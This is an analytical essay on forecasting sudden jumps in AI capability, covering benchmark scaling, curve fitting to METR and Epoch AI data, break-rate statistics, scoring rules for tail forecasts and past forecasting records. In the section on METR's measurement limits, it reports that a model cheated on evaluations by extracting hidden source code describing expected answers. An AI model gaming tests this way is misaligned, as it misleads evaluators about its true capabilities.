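*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics, in a model's errors on single examples and in its internal workings. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of 34 language models in which every model with more than one layer abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict what came next. This happened after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, as a particular mechanism formed inside the models.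 When the researchers altered the design so that the mechanism could form more easily, the improvement came earlier in the larger models, and even one-layer models gained the ability.

That jump has an identifiable cause, but it happened within a training run. Today's leading models train on trillions of tokens and pass that point almost immediately. An abrupt change during training affects a yearly forecast only if one released model stopped training before the change and the next trained past it.

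*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports a finding by Du and colleagues that matters more for forecasts across models. They found that abilities appear once a model's average prediction error falls below a threshold, even when continuous metrics are used to measure those abilities. Since that error usually falls smoothly as models grow, a forecaster who knew the threshold could estimate when an ability would arrive. For a new ability, though, nobody knows the threshold until some model has crossed it. The paper also cites Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt.

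### How a smooth total hides abrupt parts

A model's average error can fall smoothly even when many sudden changes occur during training. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that breakthroughs are frequent but averaging hides them. They grouped examples on which a model's error changed in similar ways, and the groups corresponded to recognisable skills in arithmetic and English. Barez and colleagues describe one theory, that models learn separate units of ability, each perhaps abruptly. In this theory, some units are useful more often than others, so the model learns them at different times and total error falls smoothly.

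The same could be true of AI progress as a whole. Suppose progress consists of equal-sized breakthroughs that arrive at random. With an average of 100 a year, yearly progress typically varies by about 10%, and it almost never reaches twice the usual amount. With an average of four a year, it varies by about 50%, and each year has a 5% chance of at least twice the usual progress. A steady trend may therefore consist entirely of jumps, provided they are small, numerous and independent. A jump in the total would then require one exceptionally large breakthrough or a common cause that produces many at once, and a steady record is weak evidence against either. But a dangerous ability could come from just one of the small jumps, so it could appear suddenly without a jump in the total.

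A sudden jump can also have a gradual cause. Barez and colleagues describe small models whose performance on new examples stayed poor for a long time and then suddenly improved, although the mechanism responsible had been forming gradually. Measures of that mechanism might have given an early warning. But researchers nearly always find such measures by studying the finished model, and have rarely predicted a change before it happened.

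### ARC-AGI-3 and the ECI

A benchmark score can also jump without any breakthrough, as the score on the introduction's invented test did. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) traces such jumps to tests that score a gradually rising ability as pass or fail. The next example uses the log odds introduced earlier, with natural logarithms, and ability rises in equal steps of 2 units.

| Log odds | Score | Gain in percentage points |
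|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | |
| −1 | 27% | 22 |
| 1 | 73% | 46 |
| 3 | 95% | 22 |

The middle step adds twice as many points as the others, although ability grew by the same amount each time.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 look like a much larger jump. The ARC Prize Foundation measured the best model at 0.50% when it released the benchmark in March. It measured Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in late July and GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in early September, using its neutral Standard harness for GPT-6 Astra.

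| Model | Score | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |

The apparent acceleration after July depends on the scale. In percentage points, the score rose more than three times as fast after July as before, but in log odds it rose by roughly one unit a month in both periods. Three scores are too few to establish a trend, and log odds are very sensitive near zero, so a first score of 1% would have cut the earlier rise by 0.7 units.

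The ECI moved much more steadily. Epoch AI's figures rise from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with a recent trend of 14 or 15. At that pace, the index would gain about seven points between March and early September, while the log odds on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 5.8. In the ECI's formula, a benchmark with a steepness of about 0.8 per point would show that rise without any jump in general capability. Half a year of ordinary progress would take its score from 5% to 95%. The invented test in the introduction is less steep, at 0.5 per point.

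So the leap on ARC-AGI-3 is not by itself evidence that general capability jumped, but the models may have become much better at exploring unfamiliar environments. A jump in one skill might barely show in the ECI. If the ECI were a simple average and a tenth of it jumped by 30 points, the total would rise by only three, or about two months of progress. To distinguish such a jump from ordinary progress, one would have to run many models with known ECI scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the same harness. If their scores rose with ECI along one steep curve, that would point to ordinary progress, whereas a break in the curve at the newest models would suggest a real jump in that skill.

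The harness would have to stay the same because GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The gap is 6.4 log-odds units, more than the whole rise from March to September. That figure may exaggerate the effect of the harness, since small changes in a score near 100% produce large changes in log odds, just as they do near zero.

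## What the short record of AI progress can identify

An integrated model requires estimates of how often jumps happen and how large they are, while separate models require an ordinary trend and an alarm for jumps with known rates of false alarms and missed jumps. For AI, these estimates have to come from a few years of data, in which the pace of progress has changed perhaps once or twice.

### Eight curves for the same data

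Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful comparison so far of the curves that AI progress might be following. It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the curves' formulas, t is time in years and the other letters are constants.

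| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | The rate of progress is constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own starting level and their own rate |
| Line with an optional bend | One line, or two that meet | The rate changes once, if the data justify it |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | The rate rises, but more and more slowly |
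| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | The rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | The rate ends up rising by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | The measure becomes infinite at a fixed date |

To guard against overfitting, Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation, which scores curves on later data than they were fitted to. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and predicted those released afterwards. It then added one observation, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this until it reached the end of the record. The main score was the typical error on models released within six months of each cutoff. Epoch AI chose the six-month window in advance, as a compromise between forecasting a useful distance ahead and having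 enough later data to check the forecasts.

It also prepared the data in four ways. One used only record-setting models, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two assigned a value to every day, so that a period with many releases wouldn't look like a period of faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same each time.

The reasoning split did best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started above the older trend and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models, so the 2024 change was both a jump and a change in slope. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on that test and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. But WeirdML has only about a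 year of data from before reasoning models, so the comparison could easily have missed a real break.

Epoch AI then checked how stable the rankings were by dropping one observation at a time, or a tenth of the record for the daily data. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best. On each of the three measures that sped up, several other accelerating curves performed well, and Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

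A small calculation shows why. Suppose an index gains 8 points a year for 21 months and then 15 points a year for another 21, roughly the ECI's rates before and after April 2024. We can fit a quadratic to this bent line and then extend both the line and the curve.

| Period | Gap between the bent line and the quadratic |
|---|---|
| During the 42 months | At most 1.2 points |
| 6 months later | 2.8 points |
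| 1 year later | 5.7 points |
| 2 years later | 14.4 points |

If individual models scatter by about three points around the trend, neither the record nor a six-month forecast is enough to reliably distinguish the bent line from the quadratic. Yet after two years the two curves differ by about a year of progress. Only the bent line contains a sudden change, so the same data are compatible with one break or with none.

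Looking for subtler patterns requires even more data. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) proposes searching for periods in which the acceleration itself increases. It tests a detector for them on simulated series because suitable real ones were lacking. Estimating the change in acceleration from evenly spaced readings requires taking differences three times in succession, which makes independent noise about 4.5 times as large.

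The reasoning split describes the past well, but it can't predict the next break. A forecaster using it in August 2024 would have had only the line for non-reasoning models, which gave no sign that the first reasoning model would arrive in September. Epoch AI also already knew about reasoning models when it added the split to its list of candidates. Cross-validation tests a curve's predictions, but it doesn't correct for choosing the candidates with hindsight. The next break may separate models by some property that nobody is recording yet.

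Even the cause of the last break is uncertain. Within a few months, companies began using more computing power when models answer, expanded reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out their reasoning. Epoch AI points out that these changes overlap but are not identical. If the extra reinforcement learning caused most of the speedup, as Kokotajlo thinks, the faster rate may not last.

The break may also be confined to certain kinds of work. The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward a model for correct ones during training. According to Newsroom America, one of the judgment tasks in METR's November update was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Results like that show a weakness at one date, but we can't tell whether judgment is improving along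 its own straight line because there is no earlier series for comparison.

### A curve that levels off

The February 2026 paper *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, discussed earlier for dividing capability into two components, also fits a single sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that steepens until its inflection point and then levels off. The best fit put that point on 6 June 2025, so by this account the slowdown had already begun. METR had earlier found an inflection point far in the future.

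The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the sigmoid, because it was fitted to minimise this error, while METR's exponential was fitted to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon. The paper acknowledges that differences like this make the comparison unfair. Measured in minutes, missing a two-minute horizon by a factor of two adds only 4 to the total squared error, while missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% adds 256, so the sigmoid depends almost entirely on the last few models.

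A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, so an inflection around June 2025, when METR's best horizons were between one and a half and two hours, implies a ceiling of roughly three to four hours. METR had already put Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours in December, but the paper's data stop at a model from November. Two weeks after the paper appeared, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which it later put at about 12 hours. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the paper first in a list of mistaken forecasts that a trend would flatten, ahead of official forecasts for solar power and birth rates.

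METR objects to estimating a ceiling by fitting a sigmoid to the data. The early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so until growth visibly slows, tiny changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This also limits what METR can claim, because the same data can't rule out a ceiling a few doublings away.

The paper's two-component model matched the general shape of progress through the spring of 2026 better than the single sigmoid did. It stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattens only after that. METR's November update reportedly found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, which is evidence against the flattening, though not yet strong evidence. The paper presents the plateau as a plausible alternative and says it is not trying to establish a rigorous forecast. It does succeed in showing that a few models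 can support very different futures.

### How the window and the tasks change the growth rate

A forecaster who accepts an exponential trend still has to decide when it begins. In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its horizon estimates, and reported doubling times for three windows. The last column below starts from METR's estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and counts a working month as 167 hours.

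| Window begins | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time to reach a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 2.7 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 1.8 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.2 years |

Adding newer models barely changed the estimates for the two longer windows. Dror Poleg's data dashboard, which uses METR's results up to April 2026, gives about 188 days for the whole record and 129 days since 2023. The large differences between estimates come from the choice of starting date. A long window averages over any change in the trend, while a short one leaves few models to fit, and the new version had only 11 record-setting models in total.

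Changing the tasks also changes the measured trend. For the new version, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Between the GPT-4 version of November 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 34-fold on the old tasks and 89-fold on the new ones. The new tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new suite is better overall but probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty, so it measures a slightly different trend.

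Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same gain in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

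By METR's new estimates, the horizon was below four minutes in late 2023 and reached an hour in early 2025, so the best models crossed the easy stretch just when growth seemed to speed up. That may explain some of the apparent acceleration, but it can't explain all of it, because the ECI and the mathematics index also sped up, and the horizon kept growing quickly beyond the easy stretch.

### The limits of METR's measurements

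In January, one of the main METR researchers behind the horizon wrote in a METR note on its limitations that many people overstate its precision. In March, METR analysed the main sources of error. The most important is the choice of tasks, which often leaves the horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The suite has only about 230 tasks, and excluding the publicly available ones would cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about seven. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is just very good at the kind of optimisation problem several of them involve.

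The task times are noisy. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. By its analysis, four in five such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. Since the longest listed times are likely to be overestimates, correcting for the noise might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

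Better performance can also lower the horizon estimated from the fitted curve. METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the estimate fell from 12 hours to nine. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve slope more gently, which pushed its halfway point out to longer tasks.

With a doubling time of 89 days, an error of a factor of two equals about three months of progress. That error is tolerable in a forecast of several years, but it makes a jump of a few months hard to distinguish from measurement error. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest, because the models are tested on mostly the same tasks and their estimates share many of the same errors.

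The scoring rules became a larger problem in June. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. R&D World reports that the model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

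| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considered none of these estimates a robust measurement. The highest is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or over a year of progress at the recent rate. A forecaster could find a large jump or no jump by changing one rule.

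METR's readings are also unreliable above 16 hours, a limit it announced on the day it added Claude Mythos Preview. A task suite like this can show that a model has surpassed its longest tasks but not by how much, so the measurement is worst when a model is far above trend. METR's newer, longer tasks should help, but joining their results to the old series could create another artificial change in slope.

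### How often progress breaks

The data do constrain the ordinary rate of progress. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained 0.55 units a year on the study's original scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The top of that interval is only about one and a half times the bottom.

The rate of breaks is another matter. Suppose the record covers 3.5 years and contains one break, the arrival of reasoning models. If breaks arrive at random at a constant average rate, and m is the average number in 3.5 years, the standard 95% interval for m runs between two values:

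lower limit: chance of one or more breaks = 1 − e^(−m) = 0.025, so m = 0.025

upper limit: chance of one break or none = e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.025, so m = 5.57

Dividing by 3.5 gives a rate between 0.007 and 1.6 breaks a year, a 220-fold range. The chance of at least one break in the next year is 1 − e^(−rate), so it could be anywhere from 0.7% to 80%.

Even the count of one break is open to dispute. Someone who sees a smoothly accelerating curve would count none, and someone who thinks progress sped up again in late 2025 would count two.

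| Breaks in 3.5 years | Breaks per year, 95% interval | Chance of at least one next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1.05 | 0% to 65% |
| 1 | 0.007 to 1.6 | 0.7% to 80% |
| 2 | 0.07 to 2.1 | 7% to 87% |

More data would narrow the interval slowly. Even with ten breaks in 35 years, the interval for the chance of a break in the next year would still run from 13% to 41%.

Choosing a prior produces a single answer, but that answer depends mostly on the prior. For example, three forecasters might use exponential priors for the yearly rate of breaks, with means of one break every 50 years, every five years and every year. If all three correctly update on seeing one break in 3.5 years, they would put the chance of another in the next year at 4%, 20% and 33%.

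Astral Codex Ten suggests a default for people who know nothing about what drives a trend, which is to expect it to last about as long again as it has lasted already. In its simplest form, the rule is:

chance that the trend ends within s more years = s ÷ (age of the trend + s)

The chance that the trend in AI ends within two years is 22% if it began in 2019 and is seven years old, but 50% if it began with reasoning models in 2024 and is two years old. With this rule, the forecaster doesn't have to choose a jump rate but still has to decide when the last break happened.

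Separate models have the same problem. If an indicator rose before the only break on record, its hit rate is one out of one, which gives a 95% interval from 2.5% to 100%. The sizes of jumps are just as hard to estimate, because a single jump provides one example of a size and no information about how much sizes vary. Both approaches can estimate the ordinary trend from the data, but most of their assumptions about breaks have to come from elsewhere.

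### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2026, shows how hard it is to decide whether a break has happened. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found that the model was above both trends the institute had fitted to AI's cyber capabilities. Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about AI progress, read the model's ECI score as close to trend. Both can be right, because the ECI averages over many skills. Forecasters would then record the model as a jump in cyber capability but as ordinary progress in general capability.

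A second disagreement is about whether Mythos was a single step or part of a faster slope. METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November, has newer data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's own benchmark index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. To allow for other uncertainties, METR widened the range to between 1.3 and 3. An earlier estimate, in the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes new, unreleased Anthropic models.

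If the old rate was 15 points a year, progress at 1.9 times that rate from October 2025 would be about 7 points above trend by April 2026. A single step of 7 points in April would look the same at that date. By October 2026, the faster slope would be 13.5 points above trend, while the step would still be 7 points above. Only evidence from the months after Mythos can separate the two, which is why Mowshowitz puts so much weight on the unreleased models.

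Outsiders can't check that evidence properly. METR says Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of what METR had found most useful for its conclusions. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster.

The public ECI doesn't show a doubling in the rate of progress. If the whole frontier had moved at 15 points a year until October 2025 and 1.9 times as fast afterwards, it would have reached about 179 by September 2026, instead of 167. Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors, or its best models may be well ahead of anything on the public list. A forecaster would probably count one more break in Anthropic's internal series than in the public index, and that extra break alone raises the lower limit for the chance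 of a break next year from 0.7% to 7%.

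## How to judge tail forecasts and alarms

So few sudden jumps are on record that a forecast of them can be badly wrong for years before anyone can tell. Forecasters therefore disagree about both the probability of a jump and what would make one tail forecast better than another.

### Two scores for a whole distribution

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened (or of the probability density, if the outcome is a number). For a yes-or-no event, it is zero for someone who was certain and right, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to every possible threshold z:

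CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − I(z))² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, and I(z) is 1 if the outcome was at most z and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is a penalty, so lower is better. If a forecaster names one number with certainty, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome.

Both scores are proper, so forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they believe. But the two scores treat tails very differently. The table applies them to the earlier ECI example, where one forecast had a mean gain of 15 points and no jumps, and the other added a jump every five years on average.

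| Actual gain | Log score, no jumps | Log score, with jumps | CRPS, no jumps | CRPS, with jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −2.0 | −2.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 25 | −7.6 | −4.3 | 8.3 | 6.1 |
| 35 | −24.2 | −5.9 | 18.3 | 15.2 |

The jump forecast does slightly worse in a year when the gain is exactly 15. One year with a gain of 25 makes up for about 18 such years under the log score, but only six under the CRPS. Choosing a score is therefore partly a decision about how much the tail matters.

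### Ten quiet years

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance each year and another gives it 10%. Adding up their log scores gives:

| Record | Forecaster who gives 1% | Forecaster who gives 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years without the event | −0.10 | −1.05 |
| The same ten years, then the event | −4.7 | −3.4 |

The ranking reverses in a single year because one event outweighs about 24 quiet years. Neither result is strong evidence. Someone who began with no preference between the two forecasters should give the 1% forecaster a 72% chance of being right after the ten quiet years, and the 10% forecaster a 79% chance after the event.

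A short tournament is even less informative. If the true chance of an event is 10% a year, three years pass without it 73% of the time, and a forecaster who said 1% then outscores one who correctly said 10%. Asking about 100 independent events would reduce the chance of that mistake to below 1%. But questions about AI are rarely independent, since one new training method can raise scores on many benchmarks at once.

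### The forecaster's dilemma

The public often checks forecasts of an event only after the event has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and Italy's supreme court acquitted them three years later. If people judge forecasts only when a disaster happens, the best strategy is to predict one every time. In the 11-year example above, a forecaster who gave the event a 100% chance every year would get a perfect score in year 11, and nobody would check the other ten years.

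Lerch and colleagues showed the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes that had a standard deviation of 1. A third of the variance was predictable and the rest was noise. One forecaster knew the predictable part, one always gave the same bell curve, and an "extremist" knew the predictable part but added 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives each forecaster's average CRPS.

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Only the highest 5% of outcomes |
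|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Same curve every time | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

In this simulation, the extremist forecaster scores by far the worst overall but the best when only extreme outcomes are counted. Even a perfect forecaster looks too cautious on those outcomes, because an extreme outcome is usually partly luck. When the outcome is 3, the perfect forecaster's central estimate averages only 1. This problem disappears when outcomes are mostly predictable, so it matters most for hard-to-predict events like jumps in AI capability.

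*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who expect to be judged this way have a reason to exaggerate, since they aren't penalized for a warning if the event never comes. Lerch and colleagues cite a study that found a related pattern in the *Wall Street Journal*'s surveys of economists, where those who did best on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

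A forecaster who drops every surprising year, on the grounds that the ordinary regime must have ended, is also selecting cases by outcome, which makes the ordinary forecast look better than it is. A forecaster can fairly select cases using information available beforehand, for example by reporting a separate score for years in which an alarm did not go off, provided the alarm's status was public before the outcome.

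### Weighting the tail

Threshold-weighted scores emphasise extremes without discarding the ordinary cases. The weighted CRPS adds up the squared gaps only for thresholds above some high value r:

weighted CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − I(z))² dz, for z above r

Every year still counts, including quiet years, when the forecaster receives a small penalty for any probability they put above r. This discourages exaggeration. With r set at the level that the highest 5% of outcomes exceed, the extremist's average penalty in the simulation is 0.575, compared with 0.018 for the informed forecaster.

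In the ECI example with r at 25 points, a year with a gain of 15 gives the jump forecast a penalty of about 0.03 and the no-jump forecast almost none. A year with a gain of 35 gives the jump forecast a penalty of 9.1 and the no-jump forecast 10.0. That difference offsets the jump forecast's extra penalties from about 32 quiet years, but only if such a year occurs during the scoring period.

Weighting removes the reward for exaggeration, but it can't make up for a lack of extreme events in the record, which Lerch and colleagues found to be a serious limit. If no outcome exceeds the threshold, the forecast with the thinner tail always scores better. They tested weighted scores on samples of 100 outcomes from a fat-tailed distribution, comparing a bell curve with a forecast that had a fatter, more accurate tail. As the threshold rose, the weighted scores became less likely to identify the better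 forecast and more likely to favour the bell curve. The ordinary log score often did as well or better.

### When a probability is high enough to act on

Another way to judge a forecast is by the decisions it leads to. The earlier safeguard example followed a general rule. If protection costs C and prevents a loss of L, it is worth buying when:

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ L

The hypothetical alarm used earlier for regime probabilities left a 31% chance of a regime change when it sounded and a 2.7% chance when it was silent. If protection costs 20% of the loss, it is justified only when the alarm sounds. The table uses the same 1,000 years as before, 100 of them with a regime change, and sets the loss at 100 units and the cost of protection at 20.

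| Policy | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Never protect | 10,000 |
| Always protect | 20,000 |
| Protect only after an alarm | 7,200 |
| Protect only before a real change | 2,000 |

The alarm is worth having for anyone whose cost ratio is between 2.7% and 31%, even though 180 of its 260 warnings are false. Anyone with a lower ratio should protect all the time and anyone with a higher one should never protect, so the alarm would not change the decision in either case.

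Taleb challenged Tetlock on whether it matters if a forecast moves from 15% to 17%. By the same reasoning, it matters only to people whose cost ratio lies between those numbers. The rule also covers Taleb's concern about the size of losses, because L has to be the average loss if the event occurs. Suppose protection costs $4 billion and prevents any loss above $10 billion. With a tail exponent of 2, the average such loss is $20 billion, so the protection is worth buying only if the probability exceeds 20%. With an exponent of 1.2, the average is $60 billion and a probability of 7% is enough.

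An alarm that comes without a probability can't receive a log score, but it can still prompt a review. Suppose a review after each alarm costs one unit, confirms nine in ten of the real changes and wrongly confirms one in ten of the false alarms. Protecting only after a confirmed alarm lowers the total cost from 7,200 to 4,860. Because a review costs so little, it can be justified without knowing the exact chance of a change, as long as the alarm sounds more often before changes than at other times. An expensive response implies a judgement about that chance. An organisation that always pays 20% of the loss when an alarm sounds is acting as if the chance were above 20%, even if nobody has written that number down.

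### What happened to past AI forecasts

In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's group opened a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. Professional forecasters gave probability distributions and earned money under a proper scoring rule. On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, the best score was then 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that the result was 50.3%, far out in the tail of their distribution.

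The result on the MMLU knowledge test was also far into the tail, at 68% compared with a forecast of 57.1%. Progress was somewhat faster than expected on recognising actions in video and somewhat slower on images altered to fool AI systems. Citing only the MATH result, as people usually do, is a small case of selecting by outcome.

The contest's software was partly to blame, because it limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions. Lifland thought there was a 40% chance that his MMLU forecast would have covered the result without that limit. For MATH, he would have liked to combine several distributions, like the mixtures described earlier, but he thought the result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, for a MATH forecast without those limits. The score reached in 2022 was around the 75th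 percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

Steinhardt wrote in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that he and the experts he had talked to had also underestimated progress. The original contest predicted a score of just over 50% on the MATH dataset for 2025, but the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) resolved at 94.8% at the start of that year.

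The Forecasting Research Institute has a longer record. In 2022, it asked 169 experts and superforecasters about a range of risks and technologies, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved. The last row of the table converts these probabilities into log scores.

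| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average log score | −2.6 | −1.6 |

The experts did clearly better on these four, but across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. Experts had been even more overoptimistic than superforecasters about green technology, predicting that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, when it cost $7.50. A general tendency to expect fast progress would help on the AI questions and hurt on the climate ones.

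Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the trend. The institute attributes this partly to the number of unlikely events that didn't happen, the same effect as in the ten quiet years. It also found no significant link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so we can't yet tell from the tournament whose tail forecasts to trust.

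The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel has continued to underestimate AI. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader noted that the set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five.

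The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts, made in spring 2026, of METR's time horizon at 80% success. The horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

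Not every group has been too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Here are their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
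| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Their benchmark forecasts were mostly good, but they predicted only about half the actual revenue. The *AI 2027* scenario instead overestimated the pace of progress. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that the scenario's quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, later raised to about 75%. An older analysis of 64 AI questions, cited by Open Philanthropy (2023), found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress.

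### Thin tails or low centres

When a result is far above a forecast, the tail may have been too thin, or the whole distribution may have been too low. It takes a series of results to tell which. Suppose a forecaster always predicts ECI gains with a mean of 15 points and a standard deviation of 3. The table shows where outcomes would fall if the forecast were right and if it were wrong in three ways.

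| What is true | Above the forecast's median | Above its 95th percentile | Below its 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast is right | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| The real mean is 21 | 98% | 64% | Almost never |
| The real spread is twice as wide | 50% | 21% | 21% |
| Jumps occur every five years on average | 59% | 20% | 4% |

A low centre puts nearly every result on the high side. Missing jumps leave most years looking normal, with an occasional large surprise.

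The panel's median time-horizon forecast looks too low. It has the horizon growing from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about 216 days, close to the 207 days that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025. METR's estimate for the period since 2023, 131 days, would have given nearly six hours, and its estimate for the period since 2024 would have given about 11. Those rates are for the horizon at 50% success, so the comparison is approximate. The median expert could have done better by giving more weight to an acceleration that had already happened, without foreseeing a new jump.

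Todd (2026), a member of the panel, gives the same explanation for some of his misses in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He often chose a rate halfway between the old trend and the faster one, and he forgot how small early gains look in percentage points. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes. He predicted six hours for the time horizon.

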